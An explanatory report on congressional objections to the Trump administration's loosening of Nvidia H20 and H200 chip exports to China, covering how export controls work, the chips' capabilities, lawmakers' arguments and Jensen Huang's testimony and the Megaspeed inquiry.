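# Objections in Congress to Nvidia's influence over US chip export policy

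## The H20 and H200 decisions and the lawmakers who opposed them

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Since 2022 the US government has limited which of those chips it may sell to China. In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration loosened the limits twice, first for a weakened chip, the H20, and then for a much stronger one, the H200. Lawmakers from both parties have opposed the decisions, including Representative John Moolenaar and Senators Jim Banks, Tom Cotton, Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer. They argue that the sales strengthen China's military and its AI industry, and that Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had too much say in the decisions.

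### How chip export controls work

An export control on a chip usually requires the seller to get an export licence, which is government permission to ship a particular product to a particular buyer, rather than banning sales outright. How strict the control is depends on how officials treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they reject nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each one. The administration can therefore open or close a market without removing any chip from the control list, which is roughly what it did with the H200.

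Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the power of the chip, where it is going and who will use it. Hong Kong counts as China under these rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Ownership can matter as much as location, so a subsidiary in Malaysia may face limits because its parent has its headquarters in Beijing. The government also keeps a register, the Entity List, of foreign companies it considers a risk. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters explained in July 2026 that American firms need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to anyone on the list, and that officials will probably refuse.

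The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority over export controls. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exercises it through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department office under Jeffrey Kessler that writes the rules and handles the licences. In practice, the administration has followed this chain of command loosely. Trump announced the H200 decision himself, five weeks before BIS had a rule to carry it out. When BIS tightened a different set of controls in November 2026, its own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the National Security Council and the Treasury, which does not ordinarily write export rules.

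The 2018 act gives Congress no vote on individual licences, unlike the law on major arms sales, under which the president must notify Congress and wait. Members mostly ask questions instead. In May 2026 Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, gave Lutnick a week to state how many H200s the department had licensed for China and how many had shipped, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). Such a letter has no legal force. Members can also question officials and executives publicly at a hearing, and a committee can issue a subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce documents or testify.

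Both chambers used these investigative powers on Huang in the first week of December 2026. The Select Committee that Moolenaar chairs and the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned him under oath on 1 December and published the full transcript three days later (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). On 3 December Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Congress can bind the administration only by statute, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

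### The chips

AI companies need chips both to train models and to run them. Training builds a model by performing enormous numbers of calculations on text, images or other data, so it depends most on the chip's calculating speed. Running the finished model to answer a user is called inference. The chip must fetch the model's stored values from memory for each piece of an answer, so the size and speed of the memory often limit how fast inference runs.

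| Chip | Calculating speed (teraflops, 16-bit) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | 180 to 192 | up to 8 |

The H20 has about 15% of the H200's calculating speed but more than two-thirds of its memory, and the memory is nearly as fast. The 2022 controls cut China off from the H100, and Nvidia made a variant, the H800, that complied with them. In October 2023 the government tightened the rules to cover the H800 as well, and Nvidia built the H20 to stay within the new limit on processing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, an H100 can run 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as an H20 on AI work, depending on the number format. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 with more memory, so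 the comparison applies to the H200 too.

Buyers can make up for a weak chip with numbers. A letter that Moolenaar sent to Lutnick in July 2025, published by the Select Committee on the CCP (2025), gives roughly 4,550 as the number of H20s that together reach 200 petaflops, the point at which US rules treat a cluster as a supercomputer. (The threshold uses more precise, 32-bit arithmetic, at which one H20 manages only about 44 teraflops.)

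Blackwell is the generation after the H200, and the administration has not approved it for sale to China. Prices on the unofficial market give some idea of the gap between the two. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (around $900,000) for a server with eight H200s and more than 20 million for a Blackwell server, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. The H200 price had tripled in a year. Nvidia has begun shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, so the H200 is now two generations behind the newest American hardware. The H200 is still ahead of anything Chinese companies make, and it is useful for training.

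### The decisions, April 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. This was widely called a ban, and sales did stop. Three months later, on 14 July, Nvidia said it would apply again, and the administration allowed sales of the H20 and the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. In August the two companies agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

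Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea that October, and said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell. He took a larger step on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, a payment he called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nellis, writing for Reuters that week, described the decision as a marked break from the Biden administration and Trump's first administration, both of which had kept the most powerful American AI hardware out of China.

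BIS followed with a rule in mid-January 2026 that moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review. The rule capped sales to China at 50% of the number of chips sold in the United States and barred buyers from using the chips for military purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Nvidia welcomed the terms as a "thoughtful balance".

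The government collects its 25% on the H200 through an import tariff. TSMC manufactures the chips in Taiwan, and the tariff falls due when they enter the United States on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a charge on imports avoids that objection, or at least makes it harder to raise. The H200's rate also gets confused with the H20's 15% in debate. At a House hearing on the H200 that January, Representative Brad Sherman asked whether the country would sell F-35 fighters to China for a "15% cut".

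Sales were slow to follow the US government's permission. In the same week as the January rule, Chinese officials warned companies not to buy the H200 unless they had to. A Chinese source told Reuters that the wording was "basically a ban for now". Lutnick testified in April that no H200s had gone to China. In May Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and the TikTok owner ByteDance, but that no chips had been delivered. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few". Reuters reported the same day that the department had since approved three more Chinese firms, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips.

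Bill Huizenga, a Republican, also challenged Kessler over Blackwell chips at that hearing. On 31 May BIS had issued guidance about a possible loophole through which the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies might have obtained the chips, and Huizenga asked why the guidance let them keep what they had. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves.

By autumn, "very few" was no longer accurate. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters. That was about 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. If an H200 sells for $25,000 to $40,000, those sales would equal roughly 60,000 to 100,000 chips. Several large Chinese internet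 companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports to the mainland. The figure deserves some caution because it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same prices, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion or more, several times the licensed sales for the quarter, and Reuters did not explain the gap. But Hong Kong counts as China under the US rules, so any chip that reached it legally had already cleared the American controls, and Chinese policy was holding it up.

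Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December 2026, Nvidia is therefore not selling any H200s to China under the January policy. Chinese demand is still strong for weaker Nvidia products that comply with the rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

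Two days after Kress spoke, the November BIS rule took effect. Unlike the H20 and H200 decisions, it tightened export controls. It mainly targets remote access, the use of chips in a foreign data centre over a network, which lets a Chinese company train a model on hardware it could not import. Morrison Foerster explains that a licence requirement now covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

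Kress was speaking for Nvidia because Huang had resigned the week before, facing allegations of affairs with two employees and with an alleged Chinese spy. The company reinstated him before the end of the month. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, the written testimony for the Senate hearing, denied ever giving the woman sensitive or confidential information.

### The five lawmakers

Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House Select Committee on China (the Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party). The committee can investigate, take testimony and make recommendations, but it cannot send bills to the House floor. Moolenaar depends on other committees to do that, especially Foreign Affairs, which has jurisdiction over export controls.

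Banks, an Indiana Republican, sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export control law, and the Armed Services Committee, which drafts the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Members often attach other measures to that bill because it nearly always passes. Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, also sits on Armed Services and chairs the Intelligence Committee, so he sees classified assessments of China that most senators do not.

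Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the ranking member of the Banking Committee, meaning its senior member from the minority party. She gets staff, an opening statement and a prominent turn to question witnesses, but the chairman decides when to hold a hearing. Schumer, of New York, leads the Senate Democrats. His power comes from floor votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster and the majority usually has to bargain for some of them.

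All five lawmakers want tighter limits on the sale of AI chips to China, but they disagree about what went wrong. After the interview on 1 December, Moolenaar called Huang "very naive" about China, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). ABC News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'certainly didn't tell us the whole truth'* (2026) takes its title from a remark he made five days later. In his letters to the Commerce Secretary about the chip decisions, Moolenaar praises Trump's earlier controls. Warren blames profit and the administration itself. At the Senate hearing, she asked how Huang had spent years enriching his company at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

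The press often calls the whole group China hawks, meaning politicians who favour a hard line on China. The label fits Moolenaar, Banks and Cotton, who take that line on nearly every issue and have had to oppose a president of their own party on this one. It fits Warren poorly, since her objection to Nvidia resembles her objections to large banks and other powerful companies. Schumer is in between. Few people would call him a hawk, but he was pushing for tariffs on Chinese goods in 2005, when most of Washington still wanted more trade with China.

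## The argument that the sales strengthen China

Moolenaar made the national security case against the sales in letters to Lutnick between July 2025 and January 2026. He disagreed with the administration about the quality and number of chips China should be able to buy, but he did not ask for a total ban. In a July 2025 speech, he said that well-designed controls would let American companies "retain market share, shape software ecosystems and set global AI norms", according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025).

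### Comparing the H20 with Chinese chips

The chip export controls exist to stop China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), from developing advanced AI. Moolenaar therefore argued in his July 2025 letter, which the Select Committee on the CCP published, that the H20 should be judged by how much it adds to what China can make for itself in quantity. Much of the debate that summer instead compared the H20 with the best American chips, which made it look harmless. Kessler had told Congress that Huawei, the electronics company that designs China's leading AI chips, could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Moolenaar expected American AI companies to install more than 14 million that year.

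Moolenaar concluded that Huawei could not fill the orders Nvidia lost, so a ban would leave Chinese companies short of chips. If H20s arrived in large numbers instead, he argued, those companies could train powerful models and give them away until Chinese AI became the world's standard. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had already done something like this with R1, a free model that rivalled American ones. Moolenaar also suspected that buyers were breaking US rules. Tencent had reportedly trained a model on H20s, and he thought the training almost certainly required a cluster above the supercomputer threshold of roughly 4,550 chips.

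Moolenaar's claim that the H20 outperforms anything Huawei can make is only partly right. Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, imply a memory speed of 3.2 terabytes per second for Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, against 4.0 for the H20. That gives the H20 an edge in inference, the use he stressed. But the 910C has more memory and calculates several times as fast.

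### The rolling technical threshold

In August 2025 Moolenaar proposed a general rule, which he called a "rolling technical threshold", in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Under it, American companies could sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China makes at commercial scale. The limit would rise only when Chinese chips improved. A rule tied to American products, such as one that always let China buy the fourth-best American chip, would instead let China buy a better chip with each new Nvidia generation.

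BIS would set the ceiling using four measurements it already applies to AI chips: total processing performance, performance per unit of chip area, the speed of the links between chips, and memory bandwidth. The intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, shows how this might work. Epoch AI lists it at about 1,000 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic, with memory that runs at 4 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H20 has equally fast memory and reaches about 300 teraflops in the same format, so the H20 would pass on those two measurements once Huawei was making the 950DT in volume. The H200 reaches nearly 2,000 teraflops, which is hard to call a marginal improvement over the 950DT.

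A limit on the power of each chip does not stop China from buying enormous numbers of weaker ones. Moolenaar therefore added a second limit, which would hold China's total computing power, from both domestic and imported chips, to 10% of America's. If every chip counted equally, whatever its power, and only one year's chips mattered, the July letter's figures would put this limit at 1.4 million chips, or 10% of 14 million. Subtracting Huawei's 200,000 would leave room for 1.2 million American chips, six times Huawei's own output.

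The result depends heavily on the two inputs, and both look doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million units worldwide in 2025, so other companies' chips would have to account for most of the 14 million. It also estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips that year, four times Kessler's figure. With Epoch's estimates, the same calculation gives a limit of 450,000 chips, which Huawei alone exceeds, so the United States could not sell China any.

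Much of the difference from Kessler's number probably comes from foreign parts. Kessler estimated what Huawei could make, and Huawei had a stockpile of more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, according to The Decoder. (A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and a 910C contains two.) It is unclear whether Moolenaar's formula counts a Huawei chip with a Taiwanese die as Chinese production.

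He wanted the same ceiling to apply to chips that Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. Fifteen months later, the November 2026 rule on remote access closed this gap, which *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) calls a major loophole.

### CloudMatrix and the H200

Huawei's progress reportedly helped persuade the White House to approve H200 sales to China. Officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026. If China was about to have comparable hardware anyway, withholding the H200 would achieve little.

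Moolenaar replied on 12 December 2025, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He accepted that one CloudMatrix can beat one NVL72, but it uses 384 chips to the NVL72's 72, more than five times as many. China is short of chips, so each CloudMatrix leaves fewer for other uses. Comparing two systems is therefore a poor way to judge the two countries' total computing power, which Moolenaar considered decisive. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power at the time.

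Moolenaar also questioned whether the 910C was really a Chinese chip. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they work, had found that the 910C's critical components came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. He doubted that China could make the chip at scale without them, "or even at all".

Later evidence supports his main point better than his doubts about production. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story in Gulf News, gave Huawei's target as up to 1.6 million dies, enough for about 800,000 two-die chips. Both figures are below "a few million", but neither suggests an industry that cannot manufacture without TSMC. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would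 have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck.

The bottleneck is now high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory that AI chips need. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI expects only about 240,000 to use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, 510,000 to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and 750,000 to use a slower substitute. Huawei has kept production up partly by making a chip with half the memory speed of the 910C.

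### DeepSeek and the Chinese military

In a letter of 28 January 2026, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), Moolenaar argued that Nvidia had undermined the controls by helping DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from restricted chips. The committee had obtained Nvidia records showing that the company's engineers helped DeepSeek fit its algorithms and software to the H800, Nvidia's earlier chip for the Chinese market. According to one record, the full training of the DeepSeek-V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time, equivalent to running 2,000 chips for about eight weeks.

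The PLA has since begun to use DeepSeek's models. Moolenaar cited reports of their use in military hospitals and mobilisation planning, and of tests for command and intelligence work. He linked this to military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of joining civilian and military development, and to laws that make Chinese companies help state intelligence. The January rule requires exporters to certify that H200s will not serve military users. Moolenaar concluded that no exporter can honestly certify this, and that sales to seemingly civilian buyers "will inevitably result in a violation".

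The records cover 2024, and Nvidia had sold H800s in China before the United States restricted them in 2023, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Moolenaar himself wrote that DeepSeek then appeared to be a civilian laboratory, that it was on no US blacklist, and that no public information identified it as a military contractor. DeepSeek's history shows that an exporter can check a buyer in good faith and still be wrong about where the technology ends up, but one company's history does not show that every Chinese buyer will end up serving the military.

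DeepSeek is also a difficult test case because anyone can download its models. A military hospital can run R1 without DeepSeek's help or knowledge, just as it could run a free American model. The H200 rule, as Moolenaar describes it, forbids buyers from giving military users the chips or remote access to them. Downloading a model involves neither, so the PLA's use of R1 would not in itself break the rule. A closer relationship between DeepSeek and the PLA would be more damaging, and Reuters reported in 2025 that US officials believed DeepSeek was aiding the military.

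Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for guidance that would also cover the kind of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek. A buyer's certificate seems unlikely to do that, since nobody controls who downloads a free model. If the danger is what Chinese models can do once the PLA has them, the limit on total computing power in his August letter would address it better than any screening of customers.

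### The Democrats' letter and the memory shortage

Schumer, Warren and three other Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, made a similar case in a letter to Lutnick on 28 July 2025. They wrote that restricting advanced chips had been "the defining barrier" to Chinese parity in AI, according to *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (2025), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner. They noted that the administration had treated the H20 as a serious security risk in April, and they objected to using export controls as a concession in trade talks. Combs reported in *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators* that a Commerce Department spokesperson replied that the Biden administration had let the H20 flow freely to China and that Trump's was the first to require a licence.

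The senators also proposed that the capabilities chips like the H20 give China should be the main factor in deciding whether to sell them. As evidence of those capabilities, they cited the importance China places on getting the chips. That evidence was clear enough in 2025 but much less clear in 2026, when Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips but their government kept most of them out.

Warren and seven other Democrats responded to the H200 decision that December by warning that the chips would help China's military build deadlier weapons and carry out more effective cyberattacks, according to *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump's U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed. Their best evidence came from DeepSeek, which had said a week earlier that a lack of advanced American chips was its biggest obstacle to competing with US companies.

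Another objection is that exports take scarce chips from American buyers. Moolenaar made this argument in a letter of 14 January 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Moolenaar doubted that they could, because the H200 and Blackwell use the same type of memory, which was in short supply worldwide. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Making the other 1.3 million would require as much memory as making about a million Blackwell B200s.

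The argument is sound if the sales involve a surge of new production, but the known sales do not suggest one. Even the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong are fewer than Nvidia had in stock that January.

### The case for selling

Nvidia's main reply is that cutting off Chinese developers would help Huawei improve its software. AI programs are written for a particular family of chips, and most developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, means rewriting code and dealing with the kinds of faults that Nvidia fixed in CUDA years ago. While Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei lacks demanding users to find those faults. If the United States cuts them off, they have to use CANN and find its faults, and the improved software makes Huawei's chips attractive to other countries too. Nvidia told Combs that the H20 "helps America win the support of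 developers worldwide". In April 2026 Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The second part of the reply is that Chinese companies will spend heavily on AI chips in any case, and money they cannot spend on Nvidia's can pay for Huawei's research and factories. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said in July 2025, "We don't want to create demand for Huawei." Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, and Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Nvidia has accused its critics of "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", Channels TV (2026) reported.

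Nvidia also denies that the PLA needs its products. The company said in January 2026 that China had enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare". It added that China's military relying on American technology would make as little sense as the US military relying on Chinese technology.

Of these arguments, the one about software has the best independent support. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese laboratories could give Huawei the same cycle of feedback and improvement that Nvidia has had, and that export controls push work onto Huawei's chips. It also thinks this cycle is at an early stage. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not finish and went back to Nvidia. The attachment to CUDA has therefore survived years of controls without unrestricted sales of Nvidia's best chips.

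The claim about funding assumes that Huawei can turn more money into more chips. For now it mostly cannot, because it cannot get enough memory. So if Nvidia does not sell an H200, Huawei cannot fill the gap, as Moolenaar argued in July 2025. The claim becomes stronger towards 2030, as China builds memory factories. But even in an optimistic case, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028 to be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's.

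As for the "millions to spare", the estimates for 2024 to 2026 add up to fewer than 3 million Ascend chips for the whole country. The PLA may well have enough for its own systems, since a government can supply its military first. But the shortage affects the companies that train China's best models, which the PLA has been adopting.

### China's own limits, and the size of the gap

The case for selling also depends on China's willingness to buy, and in 2026 its government restricted H200 imports. In January Chinese officials told customs agents that the chips were not permitted, and told some companies that purchases would be approved only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted*. By July the government was preparing to let selected companies buy limited numbers if they could explain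 why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the aim was to ease a shortage of computing power for training while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Deliveries began that summer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, and that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

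The Chinese government can admit enough H200s to help its laboratories while reserving the rest of the market for Huawei, which weakens the theory that sales will keep China dependent. Eric Xu of Huawei has said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Defenders of the sales can answer that export controls provoked China's drive for self-sufficiency. They may be partly right, but reopening the market in 2026 did not reverse that drive.

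How much the H200s could strengthen China depends on how many are delivered. Epoch AI measures chip output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would offer the same processing power on paper. An H200 counts as roughly one because it has the same processor as an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million.

| H200s delivered to China | Huawei's 2026 output plus the H200s (H100-equivalents) | As a share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
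|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 million | 3.8% |
| 600,000 (the reported Hong Kong stock) | 1.48 million | 6.4% |
| 1 million (ten buyers with 100,000 each) | 1.88 million | 8.2% |
| 2 million (the reported Chinese orders) | 2.88 million | 12.5% |

These shares are only a rough guide to Moolenaar's 10% limit, because they leave out China's other chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design, and because Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States. Still, they suggest that the Democrats exaggerated in saying the H200 would "squander" America's main advantage, since even 2 million chips would leave Nvidia's output eight times as large. For Chinese laboratories, though, 2 million H200s would more than triple what Huawei can supply. Small deliveries matter too, since several companies have each received 10,000 H200s, enough to repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run in about twelve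 days, although the leading models of 2026 need far more computing power.

China also has Nvidia chips that no licence covers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is roughly a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. The estimate relies partly on private data and on gaps in trade statistics, which have several possible causes. If the estimate is approximately right, these chips have so far given China far more computing power than the licensed H200 sales have.

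## The charge that Nvidia had too much influence

Lawmakers who think Nvidia had too much influence disagree about what was wrong with it. Warren and Schumer suspect that Huang won the chip approvals with money and personal access to Trump. Banks, who wrote to Huang with Warren in 2025, objected to Nvidia's business in China. Moolenaar praises Trump's safeguards and faults Huang's judgement. Since November 2026, he has also asked whether Chinese intelligence influenced Huang.

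### The appearance of corruption

Warren raised the issue five days before Trump approved sales of the H200, after press reports that the administration was considering them. She and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 3 December 2025 that export decisions should come from a "deliberate, fact-based process" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They contrasted this with donor dinners at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and closed-door meetings with Xi.

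Warren, Schumer, Kim and four other Democrats wrote to Lutnick again on 12 December, four days after the approval. They complained of "the appearance of corruption and insider access" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They cited press reports of a private meeting, a donation to Trump's White House ballroom and personal lobbying by Huang, but did not allege that Trump had traded the approval for the donation. They asked whether other agencies had taken part in the decision, what position each had taken, and when Lutnick or his senior staff had spoken to Huang.

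The question about other agencies was especially relevant because, hours before Trump's announcement, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network smuggling the same chips to China. The department called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". An orderly review would normally have revealed that conflict before the president decided.

Warren went further at a hearing on AI in June 2026. "If it's not plain old-fashioned bribery, it sure smells like it," she said, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). She listed Nvidia's $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration, the ballroom gift, Huang's seat on Air Force One for Trump's trip to China that May, and his meeting there with Xi. The trip and the meeting show that Huang was close to the president, but they came five months after the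 H200 approval, so they could not have caused it.

Huang refused Warren's invitation to that hearing, and as ranking member she could not compel him to come. A month later he attended a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren complained that he had found time for that dinner, for a "$1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago" and for a trip to see Xi, but not for an hour of public questions.

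Companies often lobby over dinner, and it is legal. Warren's better point was that nobody could test what Huang was telling people. She said he had claimed that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China and that the Chinese military did not want them, but that he would not repeat either claim under oath.

### The letters to Huang

Banks and Warren wrote to Huang himself in June 2025, before the administration had approved either chip. They objected to a research centre that Nvidia reportedly planned to open in Shanghai, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility* (2025). Nvidia had said that its core chip designs would stay outside China. The senators answered that a chip design is knowledge, so it can leak without anyone shipping a product or needing a licence. They also feared that the centre would train engineers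 for Chinese rivals, and gave the example of Biren, a Chinese chip company under US sanctions, which they said former Nvidia employees had founded.

They also objected that the centre would study how to serve Chinese customers within the export rules, which they thought risked violating the spirit of those rules. This objection is weaker. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the rules, and a company that keeps its product under a published limit is obeying it. If the resulting chip is still too powerful, the government has set the limit too high.

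On 11 July 2025 the two senators wrote again because Huang was about to visit China. They asked him not to meet companies suspected of undermining the chip controls or of working with Chinese military or intelligence bodies, according to The Star's *US senators warn Nvidia CEO about upcoming China trip*. Three days later Nvidia announced that it would apply to sell the H20 again.

The senators complained in June that Nvidia was putting sales in China ahead of national security. If they were right, officials had good reason to discount its advice on export controls, however it reached them. Neither letter was about Huang's dealings with Trump.

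### Moolenaar's criticism of Huang

Moolenaar has kept his criticism away from the president. When Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, Moolenaar called it "an unfortunate end that could have been avoided" and said the country needed Nvidia to succeed, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026). In a television interview that month, he credited the administration with blocking sales of Nvidia's best chips and prosecuting smugglers. He directed his anger at Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia chips. US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. Moolenaar called the relationship "simply irresponsible", according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation to Discuss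 Nvidia and Jensen Huang* (2026).

In the same interview, Moolenaar asked why the Commerce Department had not updated the Entity List for a year, how far Huang had influenced the department, and how far a Chinese national had influenced Huang. Nvidia's revenue is a simpler explanation for Huang's views, and it gave him reason enough to oppose export controls. He testified that the affair began in late 2024, according to CBS News. By then Nvidia had already built the H800 and the H20 for the Chinese market. Moolenaar's focus on the Commerce Department also leaves out Trump, who announced the H200 decision himself.

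### The Megaspeed inquiry

Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that Huang admitted to an affair on 8 November 2026 and resigned on 12 November. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, the day after Trump publicly called for his return.

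House members questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for nine and a half hours the next day. At the Senate Banking hearing on 3 December, Huang said he had never seen any sign that Alice Huang, who is not related to him, might have links to Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government denies that she has such links.

American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled some of its Nvidia chips to China. The company's records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia hardware deals, according to *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia 'because of who they are', not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

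BIS agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, emailed them in August 2025, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Teter wrote that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official said Kessler told them to handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials still thought the contact was improper and might compromise the investigation. Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request, and prosecutors there are now running a criminal inquiry.

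These events do not show that Nvidia got the case dropped, though it looks bad when a supplier's lawyer contacts the agents investigating the supplier's customer. The investigation moved to prosecutors, which a company protecting a customer would be unlikely to want. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter testified that he had not known about the affair when he intervened.

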